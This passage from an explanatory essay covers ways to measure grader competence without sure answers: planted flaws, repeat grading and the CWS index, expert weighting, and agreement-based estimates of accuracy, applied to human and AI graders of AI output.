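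A tolerance can hide a marker's consistent severity or leniency. Suppose a question has a definitive mark of 4 out of 6 and a tolerance of one mark. A marker who always gives one mark too many will pass every seed with that tolerance, but will add 10 marks to the total of a pupil who answers 10 such questions. To detect this, the board has to check the direction of small errors as well as the number of large ones.

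Ofqual has also used the seeds to study the marking system as a whole. For *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), four exam boards supplied data from live marking, and Ofqual estimated how likely pupils were to receive the grade that definitive marks would have given them. Dickens reported in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given 'correct' grade, Ofqual finds* that nearly half of pupils did not receive that grade on one English Literature paper. Inconsistent marking was only part of the reason. The design of a paper also matters, because a difference of one or two marks can change the grade when grade boundaries are close together. *Marking consistency metrics an update* found that consistency had neither improved nor worsened between 2013 and 2017.

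The press report was right to put "correct" in quotation marks, because a definitive mark is whatever the senior examiners agreed on. A seed therefore measures agreement with them, as a comparison with a chief marker does. This is less of a problem for exam boards than for most users of graders, since pupils need everyone to apply the same standard even if it isn't ideal. A planted flaw, by contrast, gives a reason to call the answer bad that doesn't depend on what senior graders think of it.

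### Calibrating people who grade AI output

Researchers who hire people to judge AI output now use parts of the same routine. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe how Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, developed an AI model with professionals' help. They match specialists to tasks by practice area and sub-speciality. The specialists begin with a calibration batch of edge cases, and a tie-breaker and a reconciliation step deal with remaining disagreements. Rubrics for research reports are written so that a professional from the same field with no experience of the niche could score a report correctly. That makes grading easier, but it moves much of the difficult judgement to whoever writes the rubric.

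The instructions in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, describe a calibration round that two raters complete before the main work. They independently score the same 10 responses from 0 to 3 on several qualities. They then compare scores, discuss every gap of two points or more, agree on how to read recurring ambiguities, and check whether either rater consistently scores too low. Nobody can fail the round, because its purpose is to expose differences in interpretation.

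A calibration round like this can reduce differences in how severely raters grade and clear up vague criteria. It can't show that either rater is right, and Stemler's warning about training judges until they agree applies here. Two raters who discuss a disagreement may settle on the more confident rater's view. Including answers with known flaws in the calibration batch would help, because the raters could then check their judgments against those flaws and not only against each other.

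*SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, used a qualification test of this sort. Before undergraduates could judge questions in maths, physics or chemistry, they had to classify ten questions, five well-formed and five with problems such as factual errors or ambiguous phrasing. Six of the seven got at least 8 right and passed.

A ten-item test can exclude people who are guessing, but not many others. Someone flipping a coin would pass about 5% of the time. A grader who is right 70% of the time would have a 38% chance of passing, and one who is right 90% of the time would have a 7% chance of failing. A candidate can also pass by accepting all five good questions and missing two of the five bad ones, so a lenient grader has a better chance than the pass mark suggests.

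Checks during the work can make up for a short entrance test. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), annotators first practise on 30 samples, and the researchers then inspect a random 20% of every batch. If more than 10% of the inspected judgements are wrong, a different annotator redoes the whole batch. The inspectors still have to decide which judgements are wrong, so they have the same role as the senior examiners.

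*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) comes closer to a planted-flaw test. Three raters scored 209 recordings of conversations with voice assistants, 57 of which had been deliberately perturbed. The raters didn't know which ones. Deliberate damage is useful when there is no sharp line between good and bad, because a competent rater should usually score a damaged copy below the original, even though nobody may be able to say what score either deserves. The same method would work for legal memos, since a memo that has lost its most important authority is worse than the intact one.

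### Giving more weight to experts who do well

People can use test results to decide how much each expert's opinion should count, as well as whom to hire. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this in the 1980s, called the "classical model." Engineers and scientists use it to estimate quantities that nobody can measure yet, such as the chance that a component will fail.

Each expert also answers some calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the true values, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For every quantity, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If an expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

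Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain that the model computes two scores. The calibration score measures how well the expert's percentages match what happened. *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* defines it as the p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's probability statements are accurate. With N questions, the analyst computes

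2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

where p is the expected share in each of the four ranges and s is the observed share. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance.

For example, if two of 20 true values fall outside an expert's outer percentiles, one on each side, and the other 18 divide evenly around the middle number, the score is 1. If six fall outside, three on each side, the score drops to about 0.10. If 10 fall outside, five on each side, it is about 0.0001, and the expert will have almost no influence.

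An expert could avoid surprises by giving very wide ranges, so the second score, information, rewards narrower ones. The model multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration is too poor. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, looked at 33 applications of the model from 2006 to 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, even though professional analysts had chosen them for their expertise.

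Researchers disagree about whether an expert's skill on the calibration questions carries over to the questions that matter. In Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of the 33 studies. But that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weighting. A fair test needs new questions, and the true answers to the questions that matter rarely become known.

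Researchers have therefore divided the calibration questions into two groups, using one to set the weights and the other to test them. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several such attempts. No division is obviously right. With only a few questions to set the weights, the analyst can hardly tell good experts from lucky ones, but using most of the questions leaves few for the test. Leaving out one question at a time and testing the weights on it has a subtler problem, because removing a question takes some weight away from the experts who did best on it.

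Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, tested whether some experts only look better than others because of luck. If so, shuffling the answers among the members of a panel should produce equally large differences between them. The researchers did this for 49 studies and concluded that chance could not account for the differences in the original panels.

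This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better at answering calibration questions. It is weaker evidence about how well they answer the questions of interest, which may be harder or involve a future that doesn't resemble the past. Analysts try to choose calibration questions that are similar to the questions of interest, but they have to judge for themselves what counts as similar.

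The company could weight graders in a similar way, using planted flaws as the calibration questions. But setting the weights would take a lot of data. After 100 answers, the company would still not know whether A or B discriminates better, so giving B's verdicts extra weight might make the combined grade worse.

### Are planted flaws like real ones?

A grader who catches planted flaws may not catch natural ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers to test AI reviewers. His first set was too easy to be a useful benchmark. To make harder errors, he had to delete material, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The final set included seven errors that no system found, and all seven were deletions. Litvak says nobody knows how his errors compare with the ones that occur naturally in papers.

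Planted flaws can also be harder to spot than natural ones. If someone changes a single figure in the introduction of an excellent paper, nothing else in the paper will make a reader suspicious, whereas an author who makes a serious mistake has often made several smaller ones too. But the known natural errors in published papers are the ones that reviewers missed, so they may be unusually hard to spot.

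Test designers can plant different kinds of flaws and report the results for each kind separately, as Zubeldia and colleagues did with four types of error at three levels of severity. They can also include some natural flaws, taken from withdrawn papers or from drafts that were later corrected. If the graders who catch the most planted flaws also catch the most natural ones, the planted flaws are a reasonable substitute. Even without this check, a grader who misses obvious planted flaws is unlikely to be good at finding subtle ones, though catching the obvious flaws doesn't rule out missing the others.

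A planted flaw is sometimes not a real flaw. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but had to discard eight as invalid. They also excluded errors that experts could not have identified from the video, which made the test fairer but probably easier.

The intact answers can cause more trouble, because the best graders may be penalized most for catching flaws in them. Suppose that five of the 50 supposedly valid answers contain flaws the test's author missed. A perfect grader would reject all five and score 90% on this set, no better than A. Litvak points out that his original papers had problems of their own, which he did not assess. If graders explain their rejections, the author can send an unexpected objection to an independent specialist and correct the test when the grader is right.

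Test items also leak. Candidates talk to one another, markers may recognise a seed, and developers may train AI models on a published benchmark. Litvak published his items anyway because he considered the method more valuable than this set and thought others could easily repeat it with 10 new papers. A company can keep its items secret, replace them regularly and change which version of an answer each grader receives.

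Secrecy doesn't help if graders behave differently during a test. People who suspect that half of the answers are flawed will probably be stricter than in ordinary work, where perhaps one in 20 is flawed. In principle this changes their threshold but not d', so d' should transfer to ordinary work better than the raw catch rate does. Placing seeds in ordinary work avoids most of the problem, since they can be as rare as real flaws, but they then accumulate slowly. If one answer in 20 is a seed with a flaw, a grader has to mark 1,000 answers before the catch rate is as precise as A's.

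The most fundamental objection is that a test is limited by what its author knows. If the author believes something false, graders who share that belief will score higher. This limits tests less than it might seem, because planting a flaw is much easier than finding one. The person who deleted the second case from the proof knows exactly what is missing, but might well have overlooked the same gap in someone else's work. Authors can also spend months on an answer that a grader will see for an hour, and they can use what people learned later. For example, Kempe's proof would be an excellent test item today for graders who don't already know its history.

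In 1885, however, a test writer would have counted Kempe's proof as valid. A grader who correctly rejected it would have lost a mark, and could have regained it only by explaining the flaw to someone willing to listen.

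## Can a grader's own ratings reveal competence without any correct answers?

In 1885 an examiner could have tested Kempe's readers, without knowing that his proof was wrong, by having them judge several proofs twice, some months apart. This would have exposed anyone whose verdicts changed for no good reason, but not a reader who accepted Kempe's proof both times.

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports a test like this on wine judges. From 2005 to 2008, each panel of four expert judges tasted a series of 30 wines that included triplicates (three samples from the same bottle). Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year. About 10% of them consistently scored the same wine within a single medal group, while another 10% sometimes gave it scores ranging from Bronze to Gold. Judges tended to be more consistent about wines they disliked,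 so a test that repeated only poor wines would have overstated their consistency.

*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* describes a pass-or-fail test in which judges pass if they give similar awards to the same wine each time they taste it. It also gives the probability of passing by luck under several definitions of "similar". Few judges at a major competition passed, and many of those who failed had extensive experience in the wine industry.

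Doctors also give inconsistent answers when they judge the same case twice. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier study in which 27 general practitioners read 45 patient descriptions and estimated each patient's probability of heart failure. Five of the descriptions appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for the same description differed by more than 10 percentage points in 38% of cases, and by more than 20 points in 13%.

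But consistency alone is easy to achieve. A wine judge who gave everything Silver would be perfectly consistent, and so would a doctor who always said 50%.

### Dividing discrimination by inconsistency

In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau argued that experts need both discrimination and consistency. They combined the two in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, named after themselves and the statistician William Cochran:

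CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

For numerical scores, researchers usually take both quantities from the analysis of variance. Suppose a grader scores n answers k times each. Let Mᵢ be the average score for answer i, and M the average of all the scores. Discrimination is the mean square between answers, which measures how far apart the answers' averages are:

k × Σ(Mᵢ − M)² / (n − 1)

Inconsistency is the mean square within answers, which is the sum of the squared distances between each score and the average for its answer, divided by n(k − 1).

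For example, two graders might score four answers twice, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Answer | Grader A, first and second score | Grader B, first and second score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 8 | 6, 4 |
| 2 | 6, 7 | 5, 7 |
| 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 4 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 4, 6 |

A's averages are 8, 6.5, 4 and 2.5, and A's overall average is 5.25. The calculation for A is

between: 2 × (2.75² + 1.25² + 1.25² + 2.75²) / 3 ≈ 12.17

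within: (0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.25

CWS ≈ 12.17 / 0.25 ≈ 48.7

B's averages are 5, 6, 4.5 and 5, so B hardly distinguishes between the answers. The mean square between answers is about 0.79, the mean square within them is 1.625, and the index is about 0.49.

If a grader's scores had nothing to do with the answers, both mean squares would reflect the same random variation and the index would usually be near 1. B therefore shows no sign of telling the answers apart. But four answers are too few to measure the index precisely. Someone scoring at random would get an index above 6.6 about one time in 20. If the random variation follows a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for A's index runs from about 5 to more than 700.

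The index also depends on which answers the grader sees. If the test had included only answers 1 and 2, A would have had an index of 9 for the same grading, because A rated those two answers closer in quality. A company should therefore compare graders only on the same answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly warns that researchers may credit an AI grader with a high or low reliability statistic that partly reflects the samples.

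A grader's severity has no effect on the index. If A added one point to every score, both mean squares would stay the same. This is convenient if the company only wants to rank answers, but the company can't use the index to detect a grader who is too strict for a fixed pass mark.

### Does a higher index mean better judgement?

Researchers can test the index on tasks where they know the truth. In *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009), Weiss, Brennan and colleagues did this with mental arithmetic and golf. They showed 20 students pairs of numbers for three or five seconds and gave them 30 seconds to enter the sum or the product. Most problems were too hard to work out exactly in that time, so the students largely had to estimate. Each student answered 384 problems twice.

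The researchers calculated each student's index from the answers alone, then compared the students' ranking by index with their ranking by average error. The rank correlation between the index and accuracy was about 0.46, or 0.50 without one student whose index was much higher than anyone else's.

Twelve experienced golfers then putted towards a target from nine starting points, between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. Each golfer made two rounds of 21 putts. The researchers calculated the index only from how far the ball travelled, without using where the target was or which starting points were farther from it. The index's correlation with accuracy was still 0.68.

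If these correlations held generally and skill followed a bell curve, choosing the person with the higher index would pick the more accurate of two random students about 66% of the time and of two random golfers about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. But both groups were small. The students' correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true value from about 0.02 to 0.75, and the golfers' 0.68 with one from about 0.17 to 0.90.

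A simpler measure did better in the golf experiment. The researchers also ranked the golfers by how close their putts were to the group's average distance for each starting point, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy. With only 12 golfers, its advantage over the index could be luck. A real advantage is plausible, though, because the golfers were all aiming at a target they could see, so their individual errors tended to cancel out, which would not happen with errors that graders share.

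Mellers and colleagues tested whether people known to be accurate are also consistent and discriminating. They studied "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of participants each year in tournaments for predicting world events. Participants read statements such as "It is likely that China will seize control of a certain shoal" and estimated what probability the writer meant. The researchers counted people as consistent if they gave a phrase like "likely" a similar probability whatever the event, and as discriminating if they gave "almost certain" and "almost impossible" very different probabilities. Superforecasters matched or outperformed both less accurate forecasters and undergraduates.

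This fits the idea that accurate people tend to be consistent. But to infer accuracy from consistency, a company hiring graders also needs consistent people to tend to be accurate, and many may not be.

### Using the index on professionals

Professional judgements often have no known correct answer, so researchers have checked whether the index changes as a measure of skill should. *Criteria for performance evaluation* reports that in simulated air traffic control, the index fell when there were more planes to handle and rose with training, even after error counts had stopped improving. Weiss and Shanteau (2007) likewise found that the index was more sensitive to practice than counts of operational errors, which experts rarely make. In high-fidelity simulations, real controllers with a higher index also made fewer errors in keeping aircraft apart.

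These results depended on choosing the right thing to measure. Researchers eventually settled on the time planes took to cross a controller's sector, a choice that required some knowledge of air traffic control. Someone testing graders also has to choose what to measure, because the same grader could get a different index from a single overall score, a score for legal reasoning or a score for clarity.

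When assessing workers' risk of arm and shoulder disorders, ergonomists with specialised training had a higher index than both ergonomics students and members of other professions who regularly make the same judgements. In *People who judge people*, Weiss, Shanteau and Harries (2006) asked occupational therapy students to prioritise clients before and after specific training, and the students' index improved considerably. Students who scored higher before the training also tended to score higher afterwards and get better course grades, which suggests the index could help select people.

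Most of these comparisons assume that people with more training or the right profession judge better, but the evidence on credentials gives reasons to doubt this. The course grades came from teachers whose own grading would need checking. The experiments with arithmetic, golf and air traffic control avoid the problem because they measure accuracy or errors without relying on anyone's opinion, but none of those tasks involves reading a memo.

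### Consistent about the wrong thing

If a grader gave memos of different lengths one point for every 100 words, the mean square within answers would be 0 and the index would be infinite, which no careful expert could match.

The index would also fail to detect a reversed scale. If A gave the worst answer the highest scores, A's scores would be (2, 2), (4, 3), (6, 6) and (8, 7), and the index would still be 48.7.

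Weiss and Shanteau recognised that someone can score high on the index by responding consistently to an irrelevant feature. They describe a high index as necessary for good judgement but not sufficient, so a low index is supposed to be more informative than a high one.

Even Weiss and Shanteau's claim that a high index is necessary for competence needs qualification. An excellent grader will have a low index if the answers are all about equally good, because there are few differences to detect. A grader may also notice a real flaw on the second reading and lower the score, which improves the grading but reduces the index. The claim is most convincing when the answers clearly differ in quality and the grader has had enough time to read them carefully.

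The students and golfers in the 2009 experiments had never heard of the index and were trying to be accurate. Graders who know their pay depends on it could game it by perfectly applying a crude rule, such as counting citations, or by writing down their first scores and repeating them.

### When the grader remembers

Even honest graders who keep no notes may remember the scores they gave. A golfer can't reproduce a putt by remembering it, and a student who has answered hundreds of arithmetic problems will have forgotten most of them, but a long legal memo is much easier to recognise. If B remembered and repeated the first score for each answer, B's index would rise from 0.49 to infinity without any improvement in judgement.

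An aviation experiment suggests that memory can distort the index. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception* (Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, 2009), qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk in various weather scenarios. The qualified pilots discriminated most between scenarios and the geography students were the most consistent, but the three groups' indices did not differ significantly. Flight experience was also unrelated to the index.

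The researchers then added a blocking task to make participants rely less on memory, and repeated the study with qualified pilots only. This time flight experience was related to the index, and they concluded that the new procedure was probably a more valid measure of expertise. That interpretation is reasonable, but the second study changed the participants as well as the procedure. The interpretation also assumes that experience is a sign of expertise. If experienced pilots judge risk no better than others, the first result may have been correct.

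The most obvious remedy is to wait. After a month and a few hundred other memos, a grader will probably have forgotten the score, though perhaps not the memo. But the grader's standards may change in the meantime, and so may the law. *Criteria for performance evaluation* notes that anyone using the index has to assume that judgements made at different times are comparable. Mixing a few repeats into a large pile, as in the study of general practitioners, makes them less conspicuous, but a distinctive memo is still just as easy to recognise.

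A company could also disguise the second copy by changing the names and dates, rearranging sections that don't depend on one another, and rewriting the sentences while keeping the legal reasoning. Paraphrasing can also expose graders who respond to length or style. If the company pads some of the memos and trims others for the second reading, a grader who follows the reasoning would still give each pair similar scores. A grader who rewards length might give (8, 4), (6, 7), (4, 8) and (2, 5), and the index would drop from infinity to about 0.7.

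This makes the test more informative, but someone with expertise has to decide that the two versions deserve the same score, which is still easier than deciding what the score should be. A paraphrase can accidentally repair or create a gap in an argument. Some graders also have good reasons to care about the writing. The mathematician who rejected a proof because its ingredients were in the wrong order would not have agreed that reordering it changed nothing. Planted flaws avoid this difficulty because the altered copy is supposed to be worse.

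Comparisons can reveal inconsistency even if a grader never judges the same pair twice. A grader who prefers memo 1 to memo 2, memo 2 to memo 3, and memo 3 to memo 1 is inconsistent. But the absence of such a circle doesn't show competence, because a grader who ranked memos by length would never produce one.

### Repeat grading of and by AI models

Nobody appears to have published a CWS index for graders of AI output in 2025 or 2026, and studies where people re-score the same AI answers seem to be rare. Researchers often use AI models to grade the same text several times, though. If each run starts afresh, the model has no access to its earlier scores, so it can regrade a long memo a minute later.

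AI graders vary widely in how well they agree with themselves. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had each of three AI models judge the same answers from MTBench, a benchmark of open-ended conversations, three times. It measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Llama 3.1 scored 0.265, DeepSeek-R1 0.507 and Qwen 3 0.563, all below the desired minimum of 0.8. Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. These models are now more than a year old, but consistency also depended on the task. All three were more consistent when they judged summaries, although their ratings of the summaries' fluency were unreliable.

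In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), AI graders assessed how other AI systems planned and carried out tasks. Nearly all the measures had an alpha above 0.70, and execution efficiency reached 0.934. Scores for plan quality and logical consistency were noisier, perhaps because these criteria leave more to interpretation.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a newer model, Gemma 4, scored messages from group discussions three times. For individuals' total scores, 93% of the variation reflected differences that persisted across the runs. If no run was systematically harsher than another, this corresponds to a CWS index of about 41. On some criteria, Gemma and a second AI model gave exactly the same score most of the time, yet the reliability statistic was relatively low because most messages had received the same score, which left little variation to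 measure. A CWS index can be low for the same reason.

How consistent a grader must be also depends on the size of the differences it has to detect. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini grade 200 items per task ten times. The uncertainty in its average scores was small compared with the gap between the best and worst AI models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. The paper therefore recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

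The method most similar to the CWS index in this research comes from *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which tests AI graders in two phases. The first phase uses no human verdicts. It checks whether a grader's assessments stay consistent when the researchers reword its instructions, and estimates how much of the variation in its scores reflects quality and how much is measurement error. Only graders that pass are compared with people in the second phase. "Quality" here means whatever the grader consistently responds to, so a grader that consistently gives longer answers higher scores could pass the first phase.

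Rewording the instructions is a stricter test than running the model again. A developer can make an AI grader more consistent by reducing the randomness in how it chooses words, without improving its judgement. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures consistency separately from agreement with human ratings, using two small models that score every response three times from 0 to 100.

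A consistent AI grader might be responding to qualities such as tone and structure. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) compares four AI graders with a panel of experts on simulated counselling in Japanese. The AI graders' explanations often praised a respectful tone, a coherent structure and quick planning, even when the counselling had little emotional depth. The experts complained about directive counselling and shallow reflection of the client's feelings. However, the experts' scores were a weak standard for judging the AI graders, because the experts often disagreed with one another. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of at most 0.26.

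## When does agreement among graders show that they are right?

A grader who rewards length can look excellent if their own scores are the only evidence. Other graders may expose the habit, because someone who follows the legal reasoning in a memo will often disagree with someone who counts words. Under certain conditions, statisticians can work out how accurate each grader is using only how often the graders agree.

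Suppose graders A, B and C each pass or fail the same large set of answers, half of them valid. A is right about 90% of the answers, B about 80% and C about 60%. Each is as likely to be wrong about a valid answer as about a flawed one. Their mistakes are also independent, so A's slip on an answer says nothing about whether B slipped on it too. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong:

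0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

In this situation the correlation between their verdicts is twice the agreement rate minus 1, which is 0.48 (kappa is the same). It is also the product of one number for each grader:

correlation = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

Here p is a grader's accuracy, so 2p − 1 is 0 for someone who flips a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. It is 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C.

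| Pair | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| A and C | 58% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| B and C | 56% | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |

A company that doesn't know the correct verdicts can still calculate the three correlations. If it multiplies the two that involve A and divides by the one that doesn't, the numbers for B and C cancel and leave the square of A's:

√(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = √0.64 = 0.8

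So 2p − 1 is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C. The method works because the graders' mistakes are unrelated, so they can agree more often than chance only if they are all responding to whether the answers are valid.

In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) prove a more general version that allows for biased graders and unbalanced sets. It replaces correlation with covariance, and accuracy with the average of the share of valid answers a grader accepts and the share of flawed answers the grader rejects. It also multiplies every product by 1 − b², where b is the share of valid answers in the set minus the share of flawed ones. If 90% of the answers are valid, b is 0.8 and every product shrinks to 36% of what it would be in a balanced set. A company that wrongly assumed a balanced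 set would then estimate A's accuracy at 74% instead of 90%, but it would still rank the three graders correctly because the shrinkage affects them all equally.

The method needs a lot of answers. In the example, estimating A's accuracy to within five percentage points either way would take about 3,650 answers, compared with about 140 if someone already knew the correct verdicts. Most of the extra answers are needed because C's verdicts are nearly random, so their correlations with the other graders' verdicts are small and hard to measure. If C were as good as B, roughly 450 answers would be enough.

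The correlations also don't show whether the graders are usually right or usually wrong. If A, B and C were right only 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, 2p − 1 would be negative for all three and every product would stay the same. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most graders do better than chance. That assumption is usually reasonable for a whole exam, but it can be false for one kind of answer, such as a proof with a flaw that most readers miss.

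### Estimating the graders and the verdicts together

The best-known method of this type comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true response. Applied to grading, the procedure usually starts by treating the majority verdict on each answer as correct and counting how often each grader disagrees with it. It then uses these error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be valid, giving more weight to graders who seem accurate. It re-estimates the error rates from the new probabilities and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

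The result can overrule a majority. Suppose A passes an answer that B and C both fail. If valid and flawed answers are equally common, the odds that it is valid are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 1.5

or 60%, even though two of the three graders rejected it.

The model estimates separate error rates for each true category, so it can distinguish a grader who passes too many flawed answers from one who fails too many valid ones. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the original data, in which anaesthetists used a standard form to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated the forms three times, several weeks apart.

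With so few patients, the original method often estimates that a rater makes a certain mistake exactly 0% or 100% of the time, which is implausible. Pullin and colleagues prefer a Bayesian version that starts from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time. By default, this assumption has about as much weight as eight observations. It prevents extreme estimates, but it also gives the raters some credit for accuracy before anyone has looked at their work.

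The repeated steps can also settle on a solution that no small adjustment improves, even though a very different one would fit better. This is more likely when the starting majority verdicts are poor, so Parisi and colleagues start from the pattern of agreement among graders instead. In one of their simulations, 100 graders of widely varying ability, some worse than chance, judged 600 questions. The most accurate grader came first in the estimated ranking at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time.

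Anthropologists developed a similar method because an ethnographer may not know the answers to questions about a culture, or how much each informant knows. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) estimate both at once from the informants' responses, an approach known as cultural consensus theory. In its simplest form, an informant either knows an answer or guesses. Someone who knows 80% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest will be right 90% of the time. We can therefore read A's 0.8 as the share of answers for which A knows the correct verdict.

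According to *Culture as Consensus*, as few as four informants can be enough when they are familiar with the subject. The less they know on average, the more informants the researcher needs. *Cultural consensus theory*, a guide to the method, explains that the formal model is limited to answers in categories. An informal version makes fewer assumptions. *Maximum Likelihood Item Easiness Models for Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (France and Batchelder, 2014) describes versions for continuous scores that can allow for bias and for differences in how easy items are to rate.

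In anthropology, consensus can be the finding itself. If everyone in a village says that a plant cures fever, the ethnographer has learned what the village believes, and that may be all the ethnographer wanted to know. Grading has a different purpose, which is to find out whether an answer is right, and agreement among graders doesn't establish that any more than the villagers' agreement establishes that the plant works.

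In *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory*, Weller and Mann (1997) tested the method on a question like the patient's. They used it to estimate diagnoses from several raters' readings of elbow radiographs, then compared the estimates with follow-up data. They also ran 1,200 simulated data sets. When the raters were highly competent, the method accurately recovered both their competence and the diagnoses, even if the raters were biased in a way that violated the model's assumptions. This is good evidence that the method works for competent raters, but a company trying to find out whether its graders are competent can't assume that they are.

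### Telling strict graders from erratic ones

Many exams award points instead of a pass or fail, and two equally good graders may use the points differently. Exam researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in the 1980s, to separate severity from noise. For a pass or fail verdict on one criterion, the model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = quality of the answer − severity of the grader − difficulty of the criterion

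where P is the probability of a pass. For points, a similar equation gives the odds of each score against the next lower one. If an answer has a quality of 2 and the criterion a difficulty of 0, a grader with a severity of 0 would pass it 88% of the time and a grader with a severity of 1 would pass it 73% of the time. Once researchers have estimated a grader's severity, they can correct for it.

Noise shows up as verdicts that are unlikely under the model. Suppose that, after allowing for the grader's severity, the model gives each of ten answers a 90% chance of passing. To measure how unexpected each verdict is, researchers square the difference between the verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and 0.9, then divide by 0.9 × 0.1. A pass scores about 0.11 and a fail scores 9. The average should be about 1, which is what a grader who fails one of the ten would get. A grader who fails three would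 average about 2.8. If this grader also passes three of ten answers that should have only a 10% chance of passing, severity can't explain the mistakes, because they go in both directions.

*IRT models for expert-coded panel data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2017) applies related models to data from a large research project in which experts rate countries' political systems. More than 1,000 experts had rated freedom from political killings on a five-point scale, and they differed in reliability and in how they used the scale. In simulations that included both kinds of difference, the models recovered the true values better than simple averages did. In simulations without these differences, the models did about as well as averages. But the researchers had based the "true" values on the real experts' average ratings, so the simulations show that the models can correct for noise and different uses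 of the scale, not that the experts were right about the killings.

These models also require overlap in what the graders mark. If one grader marks only Monday's memos and another marks only Tuesday's, nobody can tell whether the first grader is stricter or Monday's memos are worse. Marquardt and Pemstein's project creates overlap by having many experts rate a second country, or several countries for a single year. Even with overlap, the models measure each grader's severity only relative to the other graders, so they can't detect when everyone is too lenient by the same amount.

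### When graders share a mistake

All these calculations depend on the graders' mistakes being unrelated in some way, and the results can be badly wrong if they aren't. Suppose A and B learned the same false rule from the same textbook. They are wrong about the same 40 of 100 answers and right about the other 60. C never learned the rule and is right about 90 answers, with 10 unrelated mistakes. A and B always agree, so their correlation is 1. Each has a correlation of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 with C. The formula then gives

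A and B: √(1 × 0.16 / 0.16) = 1

C: √(0.16 × 0.16 / 1) = 0.16

| Grader | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% |
| B | 60% | 100% |
| C | 90% | 58% |

The two graders who share a false belief appear perfect, while C, the best grader, appears only slightly better than chance. A company that used these estimates to decide which graders to keep would dismiss C.

Adding another grader, D, can reveal that something is wrong. Suppose D is also right about 90% of the answers, and D's mistakes are unrelated to anyone else's. C and D then have a correlation of 0.64. Applied to A, C and D, the formula gives the correct accuracies: 60% for A and 90% for C and D. But applied to A, B and C, it still gives A an accuracy of 100%. If the truth were the only thing the graders had in common, every group of three that included A would give the same estimate for A.

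But the contradiction doesn't show which pair to believe. Suppose instead that A and B are perfect, and that C and D share a false standard that matches the truth only 60% of the time. C and D each apply their standard with 90% accuracy. The correlations would be 1 between A and B, 0.64 between C and D, and 1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 between members of different pairs, the same as before. No analysis of these correlations can distinguish the two cases. Testing the graders on a few answers with known flaws could, because a single mistake by A would rule out the second case.

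Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 graders, 33 of whom formed a "cartel", their term for a group that aims at something other than the truth. The cartel followed a target unrelated to the correct verdicts, but their method still ranked the most accurate grader in the top five more than 99% of the time. When the cartel became too large, every method they tried failed. A company can therefore protect itself from a small group with an odd belief if it has enough other graders, but not from a mistake that most of the profession makes.

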